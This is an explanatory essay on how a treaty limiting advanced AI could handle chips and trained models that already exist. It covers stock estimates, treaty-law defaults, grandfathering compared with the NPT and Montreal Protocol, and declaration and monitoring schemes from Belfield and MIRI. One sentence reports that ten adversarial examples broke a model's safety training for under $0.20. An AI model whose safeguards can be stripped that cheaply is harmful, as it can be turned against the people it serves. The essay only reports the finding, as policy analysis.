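# Existing AI chips and already-trained models when an international AI agreement takes effect

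## What already exists when an agreement takes effect, and what treaty law says about it

An international agreement limiting advanced AI would be a treaty in which states promise to cap, supervise or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several since 2023. Most rely on controlling the specialised chips that developers use to build such systems, and many limit the computation that may go into any one system. When such a treaty took effect, millions of these chips and dozens of powerful systems would already exist. The drafters can specify what should happen to them. Otherwise the general law of treaties applies, and the result may not be what the drafters wanted.

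No such treaty exists. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries lead in AI, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits, and comes with a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Both the dialogue and the channel are for exchanging information, and the November meeting was planned as a further exchange of views. A government can take part in either without declaring a chip or giving up a model. Washington and Moscow set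 up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement limiting strategic arms, so a channel like this can exist long before any limits, or without them.

### Chips, models and the units for counting them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a computing job.

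Training is the most important job here. A developer feeds a model huge quantities of text or other data, and the chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished model is a file of these weights, and whoever has the file can copy, run and change it. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Post-training is further training after the large initial run. It is usually much cheaper and can make a model more useful or give it new skills. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, which doesn't change the weights. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time.

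Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them tells a negotiator little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, which takes Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, as the yardstick. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, uses this formula for a holding of $n$ identical chips:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = n \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

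A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's quarterly production figures, a million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were slowed down to satisfy US export rules on China, count as only about 150,000. The measure is based on paper specifications and ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both affect what a cluster can do in practice.

### How many chips there are

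*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", a number taken from Epoch AI's ownership data through the end of 2025. The unit needs care because Epoch AI has similar estimates for physical chips and for computing capacity. It estimates that by late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026) and buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of capacity (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

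The figure of 20.2 million is almost certainly the second kind. Koopmanschap and Barten assign 1.12 million of the total to China, but Epoch AI's production figures show about 1.5 million physical chips aimed at Chinese buyers by late 2024 (Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20, and Huawei's Ascend). A treaty that capped "chips" at 20 million without naming the unit would let parties replace old chips with faster ones under the cap.

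The estimate covers chips sold, which is more than the number running. Installation takes weeks or months, and Epoch AI estimates that operating capacity at the end of 2025 was between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on the installation lag. The sales data omit smaller chip designers and don't subtract scrapped chips. Most of the individual estimates have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two.

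The figure is also nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in twelve months. Shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. If the 2.6-fold pace held through 2026, the stock at the end of this year would be a little over 50 million H100-equivalents. This is an extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how much capacity can accumulate while a signed treaty waits for ratification.

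Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its *AI chips* reports that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These five companies and two governments could therefore account for most of the stock, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no publicly known owner.

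Even a small remainder matters, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s, or 0.05% of the end-2025 stock, would take about a month to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of the original GPT-4 or somewhat below it.

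### How many large models there are

The count of models is less certain than the count of chips, since most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP and named 22 more that it could not rule out. It inferred the training computation of many of the 33 from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An inspector deciding whether a model exceeds a treaty's threshold would need the developer's records.

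Two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is labeled "speculative". Grok-3 was the first to exceed that level, in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection depends on developers continuing to use more computation for each generation, so it is weak evidence of how many exist today.

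Any count of models trained with at least $10^{24}$ FLOP would be a minimum, because developers document smaller models less well and the database covers only notable ones. These models include DeepSeek-V2, Qwen-2 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, all of them open-weight. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, also open-weight, was trained with well over $10^{25}$ FLOP. Open-weight models like these can in principle be counted, but nobody can know how many copies exist.

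The treaty proposals set their thresholds near these lines or far below them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds for regulation at $10^{21}$ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), $10^{23}$ (Tolga Bilge), $10^{24}$ (Robert Trager and colleagues) and $10^{25}$ (the campaign group PauseAI). Bilge would also forbid development above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and twelve of the models on the mid-2025 list are estimated to exceed that. Under any of these drafts, some existing models would be over the limit on the first day. Whether that puts anyone in breach depends on the verb the drafters chose for the restricted activity.

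### What the law of treaties does with the past

A treaty normally becomes binding in stages. A government signs it, and the state later ratifies it, in many countries only after the legislature agrees. Once enough states have ratified it, the treaty enters into force and its obligations bind the parties. Drafters separately choose the cut-off date that divides existing holdings from new ones, which can be the date of entry into force, the date of signature or earlier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, used 1 January 1967.

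The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the default rules. China is a party to it. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it accepts much of the Convention as customary law.

Article 18 governs the interval before entry into force. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed. This duty does not require early compliance. If a treaty will forbid the purchase of new AI chips, it would be hard to call it a breach of Article 18 when a signatory keeps buying at its usual rate before the treaty takes effect. Moving a hundred thousand chips to a secret site to keep them out of the first declaration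 would be a much clearer case. A sudden surge in purchases lies somewhere between, and the Convention contains no test for how large a surge is too large. Drafters who want a standstill from the day of signature have to provide for one, perhaps by having that part of the treaty apply provisionally, as Article 25 allows.

Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to any act or fact that took place, or any situation that ceased to exist, before the treaty entered into force for that party, unless the treaty shows a different intention. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2012, in a case that Belgium brought against Senegal over Chad's former president Hissène Habré. The court held that Senegal's duty to prosecute under the Convention against Torture did not extend to acts committed before June 1987, when that convention began to bind Senegal.

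Under this wording, if a situation began before the treaty entered into force and still exists on that day, the treaty can govern it from then on. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft of the Vienna Convention, made this point in its commentary on the article. The date of entry into force also varies by state. A country that joins five years after everyone else has five more years of past acts outside the treaty, unless the text fixes one calendar date for all.

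Take a developer that finishes training a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on the day before a treaty enters into force:

- If the treaty forbids *training* models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the training is a completed act and Article 28 leaves it outside. The model stays lawful. The developer can go on running it, selling access to it and copying it, because none of that is training.
- If the treaty forbids *possessing* such a model, holding the file is a situation that continues. The ban applies from the first morning, and the developer has to give the model up unless the treaty allows time or makes an exception.

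A ban on acts is difficult to apply to post-training. Suppose the developer later spends another $10^{24}$ FLOP improving its existing model. That is a new act after entry into force, so the treaty can cover it. If the threshold applies to each run separately, the new run uses a tenth of the limit and is lawful, but if it applies to all the computation ever used to train the model, the total is $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ and the run is forbidden. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether thresholds should count post-training. If a treaty leaves old models in place, how it counts post-training determines whether developers can keep improving them.

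The same distinction applies to chips. A ban on making or importing AI chips does not affect those already in a data centre, while a ban on holding chips outside declared facilities covers existing chips as well as new ones. Limits on use are simpler, because each training run after entry into force is a new act, whatever the age of the chip. A ban on large training runs therefore covers existing chips without mentioning them, but it does not give inspectors a way to find them.

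### The choices open to drafters

Drafters can treat existing chips and models in four broad ways, and they can choose differently for each. They can exempt or grandfather what exists, which is also roughly the default result of a treaty that regulates only production and training. They can have owners declare their holdings and accept monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declarations at the start to bring most existing capacity under control, and any hidden chips that inspectors find later to be monitored or dismantled. Drafters can also restrict use or modification, for instance by allowing inference on an old model but not further training. Or they can require owners to retire or destroy what they hold, at once or in stages. Destruction is harder to confirm for models than for chips, because deleting one copy of a model's weights doesn't show whether other copies exist.

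## Leaving existing holdings alone and regulating only what is new

Exempting existing chips and models (grandfathering) is the easiest of these courses to negotiate and the cheapest to run. Inspectors would start with new chips at the factory and would not have to search the world for the hundreds of thousands of existing chips whose owners are unknown. Companies would keep what they paid for. At $10,000 per H100-equivalent, well under the usual price of a new H100, the stock of chips at the end of 2025 was worth about $200 billion. A government that ordered its companies to scrap a large part of that stock would face claims for compensation.

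Exempting existing holdings also makes it easier for the most important states to join. Most AI computing capacity is in the United States, so it has the most to lose from a rule on holdings, and a treaty without it would achieve little. Under a rule that covers only future chips and training runs, American and Chinese companies would keep the chips and models they already have.

Regulating only new chips would place enforcement where the fewest companies are involved. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) notes that each type of dual-use good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield thinks a registry of new chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

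His list contains no Chinese company because he was writing about a regime run by the United States and its allies. Huawei now makes AI chips in quantity, and a treaty that included China would need access to Chinese factories too. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 technical mechanisms for controlling chips, Ansari (2026) warns that so few companies may not dominate production for much longer than it takes to develop the controls.

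### The argument for reaching only new chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is the most direct recent defence of this approach. It argues that restricting access to open-weight models drives users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies that no regulator sees. It proposes building safeguards into new accelerators instead. These chips would have a feature called attestation, which lets a chip produce a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the work it has done, so that an outsider can check the owner's claims.

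Most chips now in data centres can't provide attestation in a form that a treaty could rely on, and Gomes thinks only part of the feature could be added to them later. He accepts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would stay outside the system during a long transition. He calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one", because the rules need only govern "the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". If every new accelerator has attestation, the ungoverned share shrinks as new chips spread. He cites the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, both of which allowed years of transition while new production had to meet a stricter standard. Smuggling would remain a risk, which he would reduce with export enforcement, tracking and inspections.

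He proposes modest initial rules. Large training runs would generate a signed record. The most capable models would run only on identified, attested hardware, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would have to check in periodically, and those that missed a check-in would lose some capability but keep running.

Old chips may still provide enough capacity for a dangerous training run even as their share of the total shrinks. The more immediate problem is that every chip sold before chips with full on-chip controls are ready adds to the ungoverned stock. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these controls, and that the controls would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If capacity kept growing at its recent pace of 2.6-fold a year, the ungoverned stock would be about four times larger after 18 months.

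Drafters have to decide what "new" means. If it means chips with attestation, the exempt stock keeps growing until factories can produce them. If it means any chip made after the cut-off date, inspectors have to track the first few years' production by simpler means, such as serial numbers, sales records and visits to data centres. The second definition is much tighter and doesn't depend on technology that is still to be developed.

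Gomes's approach leaves a larger gap for models than for chips. A rule that ties powerful models to attested chips does not cover an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded and runs on old hardware. A threshold for reporting large training runs would also miss the cheapest modifications. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training at a cost of less than $0.20.

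### How the nuclear treaty exempted five states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known arms-control agreement with a grandfather clause. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China qualified. The date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no other government could qualify by testing a bomb during negotiations over the final text.

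Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them, and Article II forbids the non-nuclear states to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III also requires the non-nuclear states to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, including material they held before joining, but places no such duty on the five. In return, Article IV promises every party access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

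Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no timetable or numerical targets for disarmament. It mentions "an early date", but only for ending the arms race. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations, but it set no deadline. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty have never agreed on who should move first. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, China accused a "certain country", clearly the United States, of trying to shift its special responsibility for disarmament onto others.

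The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states, not just the weapons they had in 1967, and nothing in it stops them from building more. The world's total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, sixteen years after the treaty entered into force. Each of the five can also veto any change to their status, because Article VIII requires all of them to approve an amendment.

The bargain has done well at limiting the number of new nuclear powers. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, and the treaty has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Alliances, cost and pressure from the superpowers also kept the number down, but the United States and the Soviet Union probably wouldn't have joined the treaty in 1968 without the exemption.

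### The complaint that the inequality became permanent

Many governments objected from the start. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the IAEA, which carries out the treaty's inspections, the abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina, Spain and France, which was one of the five beneficiaries. India never joined. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could now join only by disarming.

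The non-nuclear states did have one source of leverage, the treaty's expiry date. Article X gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. In exchange for giving up the expiry date, the non-nuclear states obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament aims that included a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They could not enforce these promises. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has still not entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

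The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was a response to that frustration. It drops the distinction between the two classes and forbids every party to possess nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and destroys them under an agreed plan with a deadline. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has, so the ban does not bind them.

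The number of warheads has fallen far below its peak. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated for 2026) puts the total at about 12,187 at the start of 2026, of which the five exempt states hold 11,677, or 96%. Most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The total is still falling only because retired warheads are being dismantled, and military stockpiles of usable warheads, about 9,745 in all, are growing again. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. Fifty-six years after Article VI took effect, the five states have no negotiations under way that would lead to disarmament.

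In May 2026, the treaty's third consecutive review conference ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue", which displeased many non-nuclear states. Even so, the conference president named a paragraph about Iran as a very important reason for the failure. Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant had blocked agreement in 2022, and a proposed conference on the Middle East zone had done so in 2015. The inequality has reduced goodwill toward the treaty, but only one party, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal.

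### What an AI exemption could attach to

An AI treaty could copy the NPT and exempt states that meet a criterion equivalent to having tested a nuclear weapon, for example that a developer in the country had trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP before the cut-off date. Training runs are easier to fake and hide than nuclear explosions, and outsiders can only estimate their size, so a government just below the threshold would have reason to exaggerate. Exempt states could also keep buying chips and training larger models, as the five nuclear-weapon states kept building warheads. That might be acceptable if the treaty is meant to keep advanced AI from spreading to more states, but a treaty meant to limit the most capable systems would be exempting the developers who build them.

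If the agreement exempted companies, each government would have to write the exemption into its own law, because companies are not parties to treaties. Governments would also have to decide what happens when an exempt company merges, goes bankrupt or rents out its chips. If the exemption covered whatever the five largest American owners held, including later purchases, it would protect them from competitors without limiting them.

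The third possibility, which comes closest to leaving existing holdings alone, is to exempt individual objects, such as a particular chip or model. When an exempt chip fails, its owner can replace it only with one that the treaty covers, so the number of exempt chips can't grow and slowly falls to zero. The EU's AI Act applied this approach to its deadlines, giving general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply. Such exemptions can still be contentious, as states have argued for decades over whether a ban on producing fissile material for weapons should also cover the material they already have.

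A treaty that exempts existing chips would still benefit from some kind of inventory of them, which weakens the argument that an exemption avoids a search. Suppose inspectors find 5,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, and the owner says they date from before the cut-off. A chip of a design released after the cut-off would clearly be new, but factories often produce a design for years, so some of these H100s could have been made on either side of the date. To check the owner's claim, inspectors need manufacturers' serial-number records or a list of the old chips. Where those records are poor, any smuggled chip of an old design can pass as exempt.

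An exemption for existing chips loses its effect as the chips wear out, but an exemption for an existing model doesn't, because the owner can always make another copy. Depending on how the treaty counts post-training, the owner may also be able to improve the model without losing the exemption.

### What the Montreal Protocol did with old refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an example of a treaty that stopped production and largely ignored existing equipment. It covered chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. The parties first agreed to halve CFC production. According to a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, they agreed in 1990 to end production in developed countries by 2000 and in developing countries by 2010, and in 1992 they moved the date for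 developed countries up to 1996.

The definitions in the *Montreal Protocol* left existing equipment outside its controls. Article 1(4) excludes any chemical in a manufactured product from the definition of a controlled substance, unless the product is a container used to transport or store it. Under Article 1(5), recovered and reused chemicals do not count as production. Households could therefore keep their refrigerators, and repair shops could refill them with recycled CFCs, while factories phased out CFC production.

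*Polluting the Protocol* (2024), a report by the environmental campaign group EIA, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out more than 99% of the production of controlled ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering. But the CFCs still in old equipment, which scientists call "banks", continue to leak. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimated the size of these banks with a statistical model that combined production records, leakage rates and measurements of the air. It found that they were larger than recent international assessments had suggested. If nobody recovers the chemicals, the leaks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and have the warming effect of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

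The six years are tolerable, because the treaty might have been impossible if it had required governments to collect every refrigerator. But the parties still have to deal with the chemicals they left in place. In 2026 TEAP, the Protocol's technical panel, was still reporting on how to manage refrigerants over their full life and on where the banks of halons, another controlled group, are.

The banks also made it harder to measure compliance. In its simplest form, the estimate of a bank is a subtraction:

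$$\text{bank} = \text{total ever produced} - \text{total ever emitted}$$

When total production and total emissions are large and close together, a small error in either makes a big difference to the estimated bank. If production was 100 units and emissions were 90, the bank is 10; if production was actually 105, the bank is 15. Lickley and colleagues found the same effect in the records for CFC-11, where raising the production figure by 5% made the estimated bank in 2011 about 50% larger. Their model suggested that true production had been about 13% above the figures in earlier assessments. An agency that estimated undeclared AI chips by subtracting declared and scrapped chips from total sales would have the same problem.

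This uncertainty made illegal production harder to detect. Between 2012 and 2017, emissions of CFC-11 were higher than they should have been, probably because factories were making it illegally. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Lickley and colleagues concluded that leaks from the banks could not explain the rise after 2012, but telling illegal production from old leaks required knowing how much was leaking. The illegal emissions fell substantially after 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). Scientists had detected them by measuring the atmosphere, which mixes emissions from every source and can be sampled by anyone with the right instruments. Chip inspectors have no such record. They can look for electricity use and heat, but Ansari points out that power consumption alone can't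 distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, let alone a new chip from an old one.

Another exemption in the Protocol has turned out worse than its drafters expected. It lets factories keep using ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products. According to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the parties allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. An exemption that looks negligible when drafted may need a review date, in case the assumption behind it is wrong.

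The comparison with AI chips is weakest on the nature of the harm. Each old refrigerator adds a little damage, so if 5% of the equipment escapes the rules, roughly 5% of the damage does too. Old chips, by contrast, can be combined to do something that none of them could do alone, and even a tiny share of the world's stock is enough for a large training run if one owner connects it. They also need only electricity, cooling and the occasional spare part to keep running, whereas a leaking refrigerator eventually needs a refill of CFCs, which become scarce and expensive once production ends. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty can succeed while allowing old equipment to stay in use, but the harm from allowing old chips could be much less predictable than six years of delay.

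### Belfield's chip agreement and what it offers states without chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from a different part of the NPT, Article III(2), which bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under inspection. He would apply the same condition to the most advanced AI chips. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards and check whether states meet them. Chip-producing states would sell large quantities only to countries that pass. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the producers whose cooperation matters.

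The agreement would develop in four phases. Producers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. The second phase would add a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears, and random audits to check the records. In the third phase, new chips would have built-in controls. One would check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. Another would limit the speed of connections between chips, making them less useful for a large training run. A third would slow or stop a chip unless it receives regular authorisation. The producers would withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency only in the last phase.

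A state's position under this scheme depends on its conduct, so a country that fails the agency's checks can comply later and regain access. This avoids one part of the complaint against the NPT, whose Article IX(3) uses a cutoff date to fix each state's status permanently.

The scheme deals with existing chips mainly by waiting for them to become obsolete. Belfield argues that advanced chips "are hard to stockpile", since each generation is out of date within years or even months and a company that can't buy the next one falls behind. This argument is reasonable for commercial competition but weaker for a treaty that caps the size of training runs, because old chips fall behind only relative to newer ones. If a cluster could exceed a fixed limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026 and is still working in 2030, it can exceed the limit then too.

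States without advanced chips would get a way to buy them, which current US export controls deny to some countries altogether. The agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, modelled on the IAEA's duty to promote peaceful nuclear energy. Belfield suggests training, help with computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods. But the proposal doesn't set a minimum supply, a price or a budget. A government that can't afford a billion dollars' worth of chips would gain little from permission to buy them. Gomes says poorer countries would need development-bank funding for early projects, regional bodies to check compliance and national institutes able to test models. He warns that without such support, these countries would use hardware that others govern.

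Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the agreement an unfair divide, and expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access. Controls that let outsiders switch chips off would add to that resentment. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable for a few producers to hold that power. The proposal also lacks an equivalent of Article VI. States without chips would accept inspections in return for access, but the states that already have most of the world's chips would not promise to reduce their lead or even to negotiate a reduction.

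## Declaring existing chips and keeping them in use under monitoring

A treaty could let owners keep their chips on condition that they declare them and let inspectors monitor their use. The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and supervise those above $10^{22}$ FLOP. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely.

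Scher and colleagues don't think a treaty with a limit that low can ignore old chips, even if their share of the total shrinks. They don't trust voluntary declarations either, since the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### The line at 16 H100-equivalents

The duty to declare applies to any "covered chip cluster", which Scher and colleagues define as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the threshold, as does a single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 chips.

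Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster, so a threshold at that level would affect some universities and start-ups but hardly any private individuals.

The number follows from the training limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and achieve half of that speed:

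$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

The same chips would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, where supervision starts, in about a week. An owner just under the chip threshold could therefore do small training runs in private, but would need two years to complete a forbidden run. A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the treaty, could still lower it, perhaps to 8.

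The draft forbids owners from splitting a large cluster into many small ones, and it treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster however far apart they are. Physical distance is a weaker obstacle than this rule. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a week if they worked together without losing efficiency. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

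### What owners would have to report

Within 120 days of entry into force, each government would have to find every covered cluster in its territory, bring the chips into declared facilities and submit a register to the Technical Body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records and use the connection details to help estimate how large a training job the chips could share.

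Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The Technical Body would have to approve the transfer and could send inspectors to watch. In an emergency, a government could move chips first and report it as soon as practicable.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the Technical Body certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. The draft also bans reselling parts from such chips without permission.

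These rules would complicate repairs, which are frequent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware. An operator can't wait two weeks to swap a faulty server. The draft doesn't define a transfer, so a final text would need to let operators replace parts inside a declared facility and log the change.

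### Which chips stay and which move

Owners would keep their property. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, with added security and monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into a limited number of secure facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft has no fixed rule for clusters between these sizes. Presumably they would stay if inspectors could secure the site, since the draft requires relocation when a site can't be secured.

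Keeping chips at fewer sites requires fewer inspectors. The draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and the Technical Body could order a government to concentrate its chips further. Concentration also has a military purpose, because other parties could more easily watch the chips and, if the owner's government broke the agreement, disable them.

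### Checking use, and switching off what inspectors can't check

At a declared facility, inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from permitted work such as inference on existing models. The draft lets them use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators could also be required to declare their computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the declarations. Another option is to slow the links between chips, as Belfield proposes for new ones, because with the methods of 2025 inference could run over much slower cables than training.

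There is little evidence that these measures would work against a determined cheat. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their training as other work. Slow cables between chips will also become less useful if developers learn to train with less communication between them.

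Checking inference is even harder. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through ordinary use. Models have since become much better at AI research, so inspectors would now need to know something about what a model is working on. That would expose far more of the owner's business.

If the Technical Body couldn't get enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would check continuously that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is much simpler than checking how they are used, and inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's models or customers. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a meter on the building's supply would show it. Sixteen chips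 draw only about 11 kilowatts, which a busy building could hide, so small clusters would also need seals or cameras.

Scher and colleagues expect that current chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until remote monitoring matures. Owners would earn nothing from chips that were shut down. If the Technical Body started with too few inspectors, many honest owners would have idle data centres.

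### The 120-day deadline and the two-year schedule

The draft has two timetables for finding and registering existing chips. Article V gives governments 120 days for all covered clusters. An appendix on locating chips sets out stages, starting with the largest clusters. The table compares both timetables with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit, on the same assumptions as before.

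| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Deadline in the appendix | Deadline in Article V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Day 120 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Day 120 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Day 120 |

The appendix's deadlines closely match the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run. The largest clusters have the earliest deadlines because they could break the limit soonest. They are also the easiest to find, and registering these few facilities would cover most of the world's AI chips.

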